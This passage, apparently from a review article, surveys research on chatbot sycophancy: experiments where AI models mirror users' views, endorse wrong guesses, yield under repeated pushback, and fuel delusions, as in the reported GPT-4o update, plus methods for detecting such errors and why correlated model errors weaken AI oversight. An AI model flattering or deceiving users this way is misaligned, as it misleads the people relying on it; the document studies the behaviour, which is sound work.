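A buyer looking only at the first column would have no reason to choose one version over another. The versions differ greatly only when a simulated user argues for a wrong or alternative answer.

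Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version 3.7 on average for respect and the hard version 4.5. They also trusted the objective version less than the version without instructions (3.7 against 4.3). Neither sycophantic version's ratings differed significantly from those of the version without instructions, so people did not give lower ratings to a chatbot that would abandon almost any correct answer.

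However, they had little chance to catch it doing so, because they discussed questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, where no reply could be plainly false. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as how much it agreed, so people may have disliked the way the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

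### True examples that support a wrong rule

To learn an adviser's error pattern, a person needs to see some of the errors. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths tested what happens when a chatbot supplies only examples that fit the user's guess. They gave 557 people a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and how likely they thought it was to be right, and between rounds an AI showed them another sequence.

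A natural first guess is narrower than the true rule, such as "even numbers that go up by two". If the AI then shows 8-10-12, the sequence fits both the true rule and the guess, so it can't reveal that the guess is wrong. The sequence 14-2-8 would reveal the error because it fits the true rule but not the guess.

A careful reasoner can be misled more than a careless one here. Suppose the numbers run from 2 to 20. Of the 1,000 possible sequences of three even numbers, only 8 go up by two. A source that picked even numbers at random would produce one of those 8 about once in 125 tries, but a chatbot that picks examples to fit the user's guess can produce one every time. Someone who sees 8-10-12 and assumes that the source picks at random from whatever the rule allows should multiply the odds of the narrow rule (even numbers going up by two) over the true one (any even numbers) by 125. After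 a second such sequence, the odds have risen more than 15,000-fold.

Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result. Write *h* for a possible rule, *d*₀ for the evidence people start with and *d*₁ for the chatbot's example. If people voice each rule as often as they believe it, and the chatbot draws its example from the rule they voice, then

average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

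On average, the example doesn't change how strongly people believe each rule, because each kind of example appears exactly as often as their existing beliefs predict. Such evidence can't move a group towards the truth. But each person becomes surer of whichever rule they happened to state.

The experiment had five versions of the AI.

| What the AI did | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, on a scale of 100 |
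|---|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Showed even numbers that broke the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praised the participant, with no instructions about examples | 11.8% | not reported |
| Showed even numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Behaved as GPT-5.1 normally does | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People found the rule five times as often with random sequences as with the ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot had no instructions to agree with users, yet people found the rule about as rarely with it as with the version that confirmed every guess.

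Sequences that contradicted the guess helped more than sequences that fitted it (14.1% against 8.4%), but the difference was not statistically significant. This may be because a counterexample to one narrow rule can suggest another. For example, the sequence 2-8-14 rules out "up by two" but fits "up in equal steps".

People who saw random sequences mainly learned that they were wrong. Their confidence fell by 57 points, but seven in ten still hadn't found the rule after three rounds. More people in this group also dropped out before giving a final rating (16%, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the AI confirmed), so the two groups may not be perfectly comparable.

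Batista and Griffiths measured what people learned about the numbers, not about the chatbot. But someone who never sees a counterexample has little reason to suspect that the chatbot is selecting its examples. Participants could have detected this by stating a guess they didn't believe and checking whether the next sequence fitted it. In Wason's original puzzle, though, people overwhelmingly tested sequences that fitted what they already thought.

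Advice about quarrels can hide errors through similar omissions. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. When a reply in the imagined conflicts or the live chats left out the other person's point of view, nothing in it was false, and an angry person is unlikely to consider that view unprompted.

### Telling people about the sycophancy

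People who don't notice the pattern themselves can be told about it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict for eight rounds. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner above the conversation throughout. The mildest banner stated only that the chatbot was an AI. The second added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third also warned of harm to relationships and well-being.

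The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The table gives the effects of the other two in standard deviations, compared with no label.

| | Warning about sycophancy | Warning about sycophancy and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
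| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The warnings' effects on perception and influence differ less clearly than the title suggests. The warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by almost as much as they reduced the chatbot's apparent objectivity, but only the second reduction was statistically significant. The 95% intervals allow for a reduction in belief of up to 0.2 standard deviations, so the warnings may have slightly weakened the chatbot's influence, though a large effect is unlikely. The changes in perception were also small. A drop of 0.11 standard deviations means that about 54% of people who saw a warning would rate the chatbot below the average rating from people who saw none.

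Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why the warnings had so little effect. People who were warned felt just as understood and cared for by the chatbot, and its influence may work through those feelings. People also tend to accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them. A warning could backfire by making people think they understand the chatbot well enough to rely on it safely.

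Another difficulty is that the label warns of agreement "even when you are wrong", and a person who feels sure of being right has no reason to think this applies to them. The label also doesn't identify which replies to distrust or provide an independent opinion to replace them. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, knowing about sycophancy did make users safer, but those users could also estimate how sycophantic their chatbot was from up to 100 rounds of conversation.

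Distrust did not protect people in Cheng and colleagues' second experiment. The researchers told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that the same reply came from a person. People trusted the reply less and rated it lower when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement of the conflict just as much.

Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of political discussions in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots cause. A video of the chatbot validating opposite sides of the same conflict might be a more vivid warning. Viewers could compare its responses, as Ana and Ben could by exchanging notes, without having to argue for something they don't believe.

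A chatbot that would have backed either side provides no evidence about who was right, so a fully rational viewer would ignore its verdict and go back to their earlier opinion. Real people may find this hard because the chatbot also gives them reasons. A good argument for someone's own side doesn't sound any weaker when they learn that the other side would have received one too. In Cain and colleagues' coin-jar experiments, a number still influenced people even when they had reason to distrust it.

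### Agreeable advice that still helped

The harm from sycophancy depends on what else the chatbot provides. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included forecasting share prices, dividing money with a stranger and judging public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, one told to be more sycophantic, or no chatbot, before making their final choice.

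The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side. On average it offered 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, and it was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that this would push people with opposite leanings further apart.

The chatbot brought people closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no conversation. In tasks with a correct answer, it also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it did not drive them significantly further apart than no conversation did.

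Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the chatbot supplied enough useful information to outweigh its slant. Suppose it gives a user five arguments for their leaning and three against it. The user may already have thought of most of the five, while the three are new, so a slanted list can still move the user towards the middle. The ordinary chatbot in the number puzzle supplied nothing to offset its slant, because its examples were the only information participants got.

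People with opposite leanings would also move closer together if a chatbot made a consistent error that steered them all towards the same wrong answer, so a smaller gap between them does not prove that the advice was better. The gain in accuracy on tasks with correct answers is better evidence that the chatbot helped, but there is no such check for the tasks that depended on personal preferences.

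Naveed and Fain also found limited effects. People changed their rating of a policy in about 37% of discussions, which did not differ significantly between the four versions of the chatbot. In a second experiment, 198 people each used one of the versions to get feedback on two emails they had written. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions, but Naveed and Fain note that the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

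The clearest sign of an effect was on confidence, which dropped in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% of those with the version that had no instructions. Even this result is tentative, because the overall difference between versions narrowly missed significance after correcting for the number of tests.

These results are hard to compare directly with those for quarrels and faulty programs. Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot always judged the user's conduct reasonable, and Bo and colleagues' agreeable chatbot supported particular mistakes the user had just made. When a user is choosing between two defensible options, an ordinary chatbot can more easily agree in tone while still mentioning something useful.

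### When agreement lowers trust

In an experiment that Carro published in 2024, people trusted the model less when it was sycophantic, the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues found.

Tone may explain part of the disagreement. Yuan Sun and Ting Wang varied how friendly a chatbot was and whether it adapted its opinions to the user's. Adapting made the friendly chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust in it, but made the less friendly one seem more authentic and raised trust. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) warns that this gives a way to manipulate people into trusting language models more than their capabilities justify.

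Cheng and colleagues' first experiment fits this pattern. Sycophantic replies increased trust in the adviser's integrity, but by less when they were warm and human in style than when they were neutral and machine-like. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

Some of the students in *Invisible Saboteurs* also described a gushing tone as a warning sign, and one would "rather have the chatbot be rude". If people rely on this cue, a developer who removes the flattery but leaves the agreement may make user-mirroring errors harder to notice, because users would lose the only sign of sycophancy they can see within a single answer.

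The experiments suggest that people like agreement up to roughly the level that ordinary chatbots already provide, and that developers gain nothing by adding more. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They also compared the ordinary chatbot with 54 other models and found its sycophancy typical. Naveed and Fain's participants rated both sycophantic versions about the same as the version without instructions. Cheng and colleagues' participants did prefer sycophancy, but the alternative was a chatbot that disapproved of what they had done.

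However, someone who finds a chatbot fawning may distrust its correct answers as well as its errors, so lower trust doesn't show that people can detect the errors. The results with warning labels also suggest that such distrust may do little to reduce the chatbot's influence.

### Comparing a mirroring adviser with a consistent one

None of these experiments compares a mirroring adviser with a consistent one of equal accuracy. Bo and colleagues' agreeable chatbot was less accurate than the other chatbot whenever a student had a misconception. Cheng and colleagues' two chatbots gave opposite judgments of the same conduct. Frantzi and colleagues gave their model fixed stances, but on a question that had no correct answer.

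The number puzzle experiment comes closest to comparing user-mirroring errors with consistent ones. In every condition, the AI was told to show only sequences that obeyed the true rule. The conditions differed mainly in whether the AI chose sequences that fit the participant's guess, chose ones that contradicted it, or picked at random. But random examples are unbiased, so the experiment didn't test how people would do with a source that misled everyone in the same way.

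It is hard to give an echoing adviser and a fixed adviser equal accuracy for every user, because an adviser that always echoes its user is exactly as accurate as that user. If Ana is right on 60% of questions and Ben on 80%, the echoing adviser is right 60% of the time for her and 80% for him, while a fixed adviser has the same accuracy for both. If both advisers averaged 70%, the echoing one would be less accurate than the fixed one for Ana and more accurate for Ben.

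An experimenter could solve this by testing people on a large pool of questions beforehand. Each participant would then get 100 yes-or-no questions from the pool, chosen so that the participant and the fixed adviser had each answered 70 correctly. Both advisers would then be 70% accurate for everyone.

The experimenter would also have to control how much the fixed adviser's errors overlap with the participant's, because a fixed adviser that makes exactly the same errors as the participant gives the same answers as the echo.

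To measure noticing, learning and discounting separately, participants could mark the answers they suspected, predict which questions the adviser would get wrong next, and then give their own final answers. Some participants would see the correct answers to half of the questions, and others would see what the adviser had told someone with different beliefs. If the reasoning about ideal users holds for real people, seeing correct answers should help most when the adviser's errors are consistent, and seeing the answers given to someone else should reveal mirroring sooner.

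## What repeated and reworded questions reveal about a model

The researchers who built agreeable or slanted chatbots knew how their chatbots would err because they had written the instructions. Nobody knows this about an ordinary language model, but anyone can ask it a question many times, each time in a new conversation with no record of the others. They can then change only one thing about the question and see whether the answer changes.

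### Four tests

Suppose Ana tells a model she thinks Mercury is the hottest planet and asks if she is right. The model says yes. She can test this answer in four ways:

1. Ask again. She opens a new conversation and sends exactly the same message. Only chance can change the answer, because models normally choose each word at random from the likeliest candidates.
2. Reword the question. She asks which planet has the highest surface temperature, and still mentions that she thinks it is Mercury.
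3. Reverse the stated view. She says she thinks Venus is the hottest planet and asks if she is right.
4. Ask a different model without stating a view, or look the answer up.

| Kind of error | Ask again | Reword, keeping the view | Reverse the view | Ask a different model or look it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed, but easy to mistake for mirroring | Usually exposed |
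| Tied to an accident of wording | Hidden | Exposed, if the new wording draws another answer | May be exposed by accident | Usually exposed |
| User-mirroring | Often hidden | Often hidden | Exposed | Usually exposed, if the user's view is left out |
| Consistent | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed by facts, and by another model unless it shares the error |

A single reversal is weak evidence of mirroring, because a model that picks between Mercury and Venus at random will also name a different planet half the time when Ana changes her stated view. She has to send each version of the question several times. If the model names Mercury in all ten replies to the first version and in none of the ten to the second, it is mirroring her. If it names Mercury in about five of the ten replies to each, its answer is random.

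Correct answers and consistent errors both stay the same through the first three tests, so these tests can't distinguish between them. Some chatbot users have tried such tests, and developers can train models to pass them.

### Errors that survive repetition

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, made an automatic error detector out of asking again. Their method draws several answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. *Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. In its simplest form it is

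−Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0. If five answers say one thing, three another and two a third, the entropy is about 1.03. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

Farquhar and colleagues designed this method for what they call *confabulations*, wrong answers that are also arbitrary, which they describe as only a subset of a model's false statements. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a medical review, applies the method more broadly, treating agreement between samples as a sign that an answer is more trustworthy and recommending the method as a safety gate in clinics. Such a gate would stop a drug dose that changes from one try to the next, but would let through a wrong dose that the model gives every time.

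In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared each model's *greedy* answer, produced by always choosing the most likely next word, with 15 more answers drawn with some randomness. When the greedy answer was wrong, they called the error *self-consistent* if all 16 answers meant the same thing and *inconsistent* if any differed. They repeated identical questions without varying the wording or the user's view, so a self-consistent error might not appear for every user.

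The study counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). On science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. Repeating a question therefore misses a larger share of the larger models' errors. Suppose a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors, and a large one makes 10 of each. The large model makes half as many errors, but repetition misses half of them instead of a quarter. These models are much weaker than the leading ones of 2026, so the trend may not have continued.

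Tan and colleagues then tested four families of detector:

- Probability detectors average the probabilities that the model gave to the words in its answer, and treat a low average as a warning.
- Self-assessment asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability it gives to "true".
- Consistency detectors compare repeated answers, here by semantic entropy.
- A *probe* is a small program that learns from labelled examples to tell right answers from wrong ones. It looks at the model's *hidden states*, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes an answer.

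Each detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The table averages these scores over four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Self-assessment | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
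| Probe | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, with a second model's hidden states | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the self-consistent errors, because Tan and colleagues had selected them for their lack of variation. If every such error has an entropy of zero, the measure can at best rank it level with a correct answer. If nine in ten correct answers also have an entropy of zero, the score comes to 0.45, about what they found. The drop in the other detectors' performance is more informative, because those detectors don't compare repeated answers. These errors are harder to distinguish from correct answers even using the model's hidden states.

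The last row of the table shows their remedy. They feed the first model's answer to a second model, apply another probe to the second model's hidden states, and combine the two probes' scores. The gain was larger when they trained the probes on one set of questions and tested them on the other, with the average for self-consistent errors rising from 0.75 to 0.83. This test is closer to real use, where nobody has labelled examples of the questions users will ask.

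The second model seems to help both because it knows more and because it makes different mistakes. When a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answered science questions, help from a Llama model ten times its size raised the score from 0.825 to 0.879. A Llama model less than half the Qwen model's size still raised it to 0.845, which was more than an equally small Qwen model did.

### Stable answers to one wording

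A model that gives the same wrong answer every time it is asked a question may still answer differently when the question is reworded. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examines this in models that reason in writing before they answer. To save computing time, a developer might interrupt such a model at intervals, ask for its answer so far, and end the reasoning once the replies agree. The researchers interrupted models at the same point with two wordings of that request. The two answers matched less than half the time early in the reasoning and 87% of the time near the end.

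Two annotators also reviewed 134 cases in which one small model's replies agreed on a wrong answer. The model had settled on that answer in only 24.6% of them. It had not yet reached a stable answer in 56.7%, and the remaining 18.7% came from the format of the request. The agreed answer was often just a placeholder the model gave because the request required an answer. Repeated agreement can therefore make an error look more fixed than it is.

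The order of the options also matters in multiple-choice tests. A model that favours the letter B will choose B every time, which can look like a fixed misconception about the subject. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) checked for this by rotating the options. Across 24 models, the largest pattern in the errors, apart from overall skill, followed the letter rather than the content. Most of this pattern came from a single small model, so the result is a reason to rotate the options but not evidence that most models favour certain letters.

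*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) likewise concludes from a survey of detection methods that consistency checks depend heavily on how varied the prompts are. But rephrasing a question won't expose a mirroring error if every version still indicates what the user thinks.

### Presenting each side as the user's own

Reversing the user's view is hard because a message arguing for the opposite side usually contains different arguments too, which might give a model a good reason to change its answer. Christian and Mazor (2026) avoided this problem in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* by using 60 disputes about matters such as shared property, inheritance and work. In one, two flatmates disagree about whether to wash the dinner dishes at once or leave them to soak overnight.

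For each dispute, they wrote one paragraph from each party's point of view, based on the same facts. They put both paragraphs in every prompt, labelled one as the user's side and the other as the opponent's, and asked the model to answer "You" or "Them". Each dispute had four versions, which differed only in which party was the user and which paragraph came first, for a total of 240 prompts.

Christian and Mazor recorded how strongly the model favoured one answer over the other, as the logarithm of the odds. A value of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, and 2.2 means odds of about nine to one. For each dispute, they averaged over the order of the paragraphs to get two numbers: the model's support for a position (such as washing up at once) when the user holds it, and its support for the same position when the opponent holds it.

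They plotted the first number on the vertical axis and the second on the horizontal axis. If a model's answers don't depend on who the user is, the two numbers are equal and every point lies on the diagonal. A point's position along the diagonal shows the model's view of the dispute. Its distance above or below the diagonal shows the model's favour or hostility towards the user, respectively. Four invented results for the dishes show how to read the plot.

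| Support for washing up at once, when the user wants it | Support when the opponent wants it | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | +5 | Prefers washing up at once, whoever the user is |
| +4 | −4 | Has no view about dishes and sides with the user |
| +6 | +2 | Prefers washing up at once, and also favours the user |
| −1 | +3 | Slightly prefers washing up at once, but leans against the user |

In the third case the model recommends washing up at once in both versions, so a test that counted only changed verdicts would miss that the model favours the user.

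Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, favoured the user in all 60 disputes. Its support for a position, measured in log-odds, was 16.1 higher on average when the user held it. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the average difference was 9.3, which multiplies the odds of siding with that position by about 11,000. GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of disputes, and Christian and Mazor warn that favouring one user doesn't make up for being unfair to another, even if the average looks balanced. Both models are old, and they had to answer in one word, so they couldn't say that both sides had a point.

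These disputes have no official right answers, so the test measures mirroring more directly than error. But if a dispute does have a right answer, a model that changes its verdict with the labels must be wrong in at least one version.

Telling the models to be impartial did not solve the problem. Qwen still heavily favoured the user, and GPT-4.1 swung to an average of 5.9 against the user when told not to be sycophantic. Hiding the user's identity does work, because the model can't favour the user without knowing which party that is. Christian and Mazor did this by relabelling the parties with random letters, such as "Person D", and giving the dispute to a fresh copy of the model.

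When Christian and Mazor showed the original model the blinded copy's verdict, the model usually followed it. GPT-4.1 did so in 83% of cases where the verdict favoured the user and 76% where it didn't. They infer that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The gap could also mean that the words "my side" still swayed the model somewhat, which would require no knowledge of the bias.

### Pressure over a whole conversation

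A reversed-view test usually captures a single reply, but users often repeat themselves and push back. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which a second language model plays a user for five messages and adapts to each reply. In one example, the user is a team lead who insists, without evidence of intent, that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The tested model may express sympathy for the user's frustration, but it fails if it starts to call the delay deliberate just because the user keeps insisting.

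The benchmark has 390 scenarios for sycophancy. Another language model judges each conversation and counts it as a failure if any reply gives the user unwarranted agreement, praise or support. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models that were recent in September 2026. Five failed roughly half of the scenarios or more, and about a third of the failures were severe. The lowest failure rate was 26.2%, for xAI's Grok 4.6. The table gives the rates for four other models, with an ordinary system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and with instructions to be both accurate and warm.

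| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt for accuracy and warmth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |

A test that stopped at the model's first reply would have missed 94% of the failures, because they came after it.

A prompt that asked only for accuracy reduced sycophancy further, to 3.1% for GPT-6-Astra and 7.4% for Gemini, but it also made the models colder. In a separate set of 110 scenarios, Gemini ignored or misrepresented what users had said about their feelings and circumstances in 41.8% of cases, up from 5.5%. The prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth largely avoided this, though Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned it to their own scoring rules.

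These rates don't show how often models give way in everyday use. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two candidates for each scenario and preferred the one on which a DeepSeek model failed, which makes the benchmark harder than ordinary conversation. They also didn't include a matching user who argued the opposite side, so the judge has to decide whether agreement was warranted. Christian and Mazor could compare two answers instead.

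### When a second model makes the same mistake

Consistent errors persist through all of these variations, so detecting them requires checking answers against outside facts or another model. Using another model looks promising. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which a Qwen model made a self-consistent error, a larger Llama model made the same error every time on only 9.6%.

Other research is less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. In a collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors,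 as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues looked only at cases where both models were wrong, on questions with few possible wrong answers. Tan and colleagues started from one model's errors, many of which the larger model may not have made, and let the models answer in their own words.

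Shared errors make one model less useful for checking another. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they will give the same wrong answer about once, and an answer they agree on will be right 98% of the time. If instead both are wrong on 12 questions and choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, they will give the same wrong answer about seven times, and an answer they agree on will be right only 91% of the time. The second model's answer will then differ from the first's on 64% of the first model's errors, down from 93% with independent errors.

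Asking more models doesn't necessarily produce a more accurate answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

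Voting works better when wrong answers differ from one another. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had one model write 12 solutions to each problem in a mathematics competition. The most common answer among the 12 was right on 36.7% of the problems. Choosing the answer that four independently trained models agreed on most raised this to 56.7%, the highest score possible with those solutions. This test had only 30 problems, but the method also helped on larger sets of mathematics questions. On graduate-level science questions, where the models shared more misconceptions, the gain was 2.6 percentage points and not statistically significant.

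Liu calls the share of questions on which all models agree on one wrong answer the *shared-error floor*, because no comparison between those models can reveal these errors. For *M* models, it is

floor = *s*^*M* × (the chance that all *M* are wrong),

where *s* is the chance that a model that errs gives the most tempting wrong answer. Suppose four models are each wrong 20% of the time and *s* is 0.5. If their errors are independent, all four are wrong on 0.16% of questions, and the floor is 0.01%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, Liu's model of question difficulty puts all four wrong on 7% of questions, and the floor rises to 0.4%. If *s* is also 0.9, it rises to 4.6%. Liu measured a floor of 0 on the competition problems, 3% on the science questions and 14.3% on a broad test with ten options per question.

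Choosing a second model from another company therefore does not guarantee independent errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better guide to independence among 38 models. They scored how much more two models agreed on wrong answers than expected, given how often each model errs and how often models in general choose each wrong answer. A score of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 is the maximum.

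A compression program, which shortens two texts more when they share patterns, measured how similar the models' writing was. The excess agreement averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity in the meaning of two models' answers made almost no difference by itself. The overall association with writing was weak (a correlation of about −0.2), so writing similarity gives only a rough idea of how independent a particular pair will be.

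Shared errors also affect automatic grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the less accurate models scored too high, because their wrong answers were marked correct whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that model judges favour models similar to themselves and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

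### What readers do with conflicting answers

Software could run some of these tests automatically and show people the conflicting answers. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science and then showed them one, two or three AI-written passages. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. People who saw conflicting passages thought less of the AI. They also did slightly better on questions about the content, after adjustment for how many passages were correct and which came first. The improvement appeared with two passages but not with three.

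The participants' final answers suggest that disagreement between passages made them more cautious but no better at telling which passage was right. The table shows how many people switched from their own first answer to the AI's. Where three passages disagreed, "the AI's answer" is the one that two of them gave.

| | AI's answer was right | AI's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All passages agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
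| Two of three passages agreed | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Disagreement among the passages made people less likely to switch answers, by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong. The numbers are small, but 11 of the 16 people who began with the right answer abandoned it when two of the three passages were wrong. One participant was confident about Germany because it "came out twice out of the three passages", but two samples from one model are weaker evidence than two independent sources.

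Contradictions within a single answer can also make people less likely to accept it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions with answers from an AI that was wrong half the time. A few of the wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them. For example, one answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with coherent ones.

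Only three explanations contained contradictions, which had arisen by chance, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference. No correct answer had a contradictory explanation, so it is unclear whether contradictions would also have led people to reject correct answers.

Readers can't catch a consistent error by looking for contradictions, and repetition can make the error more convincing. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT's help, then tried again with follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain why it might be wrong. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases but became more confident in 19, partly, they said, because ChatGPT had repeated the same answer several times.

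Links to sources helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones, but conflicting passages did not. In the main experiment, adding links to answers that had no explanation raised acceptance of correct answers from 67% to 73% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78% to 68%, yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024) more directly compared search results with model explanations that argue both for and against a claim. When the model was wrong, people relied on it less if it had argued both sides. But they did not do significantly better than people using a search engine, and adding the model's explanations to search results was no better than search results alone.

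## What users of deployed chatbots noticed

The evidence about chatbots people use every day comes from company statements, forum posts, chat logs and interviews, mostly with people who eventually noticed something. It can show how people come to suspect a chatbot, but not how many never do. In an experiment, researchers choose the error and can count the people who miss it, but nobody keeps such a count for everyday chatbot use.

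### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case began when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including changes to the use of memory and newer data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

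Before release, the new model did well on prepared questions about mathematics, coding and general conversation. A small number of users also tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and they seemed to like it. No test required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI relied on the test results and the users' response, and released the model.

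The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

The users in the trial liked a model that the public complained about within days. The difference in the number of users may explain part of this. If one user in 100,000 were annoyed enough to complain publicly, a trial with 10,000 users would probably produce no complaints, but the 500 million weekly users mentioned in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* would produce 5,000. There could therefore be thousands of complaints even if nearly everyone noticed nothing or enjoyed the change. The change was also sudden, so regular users could compare the new replies with the previous week's. They might not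 have complained about a model that had always been that agreeable.

Many people noticed the gushing tone, which is easier to spot than a wrong answer. There were also widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI added that the model had fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Strangers who read these conversations online may have noticed the problem more easily than the users did, as observers of flattery often do. Nobody counted how many factual answers the update got wrong.

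Public discussion also let people compare the responses they got, as Ana and Ben could. If ChatGPT calls a hundred unrelated plans brilliant, their owners can't learn anything about the plans from the praise. Several journalists soon asked about the episode, which Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, called "a big story". OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up, but its accounts of the episode don't separate the effect of public complaints from that of its own monitoring.

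### How Reddit users tested ChatGPT

Some users devised tests, which Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) describe in detail in *AI Sycophancy*, an early version of their study of ChatGPT users. The researchers searched the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT for 73 terms taken from research papers, such as "flattery" and "praise", because many people who describe sycophancy don't use the word. The search found 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments by 54,014 users from the second half of 2025. The researchers read the results, removed irrelevant material and grouped the rest by theme.

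| What users did | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Watched for stock praise, such as "Beautiful" or "Perfect" | A flattering tone | Whether the rest of the answer is wrong |
| Proposed business ideas they knew to be weak | That the chatbot endorses bad ideas | Which of their sincere ideas are bad |
| Gave the same prompt to another chatbot | That one objects where the other agrees | Which of them is right |
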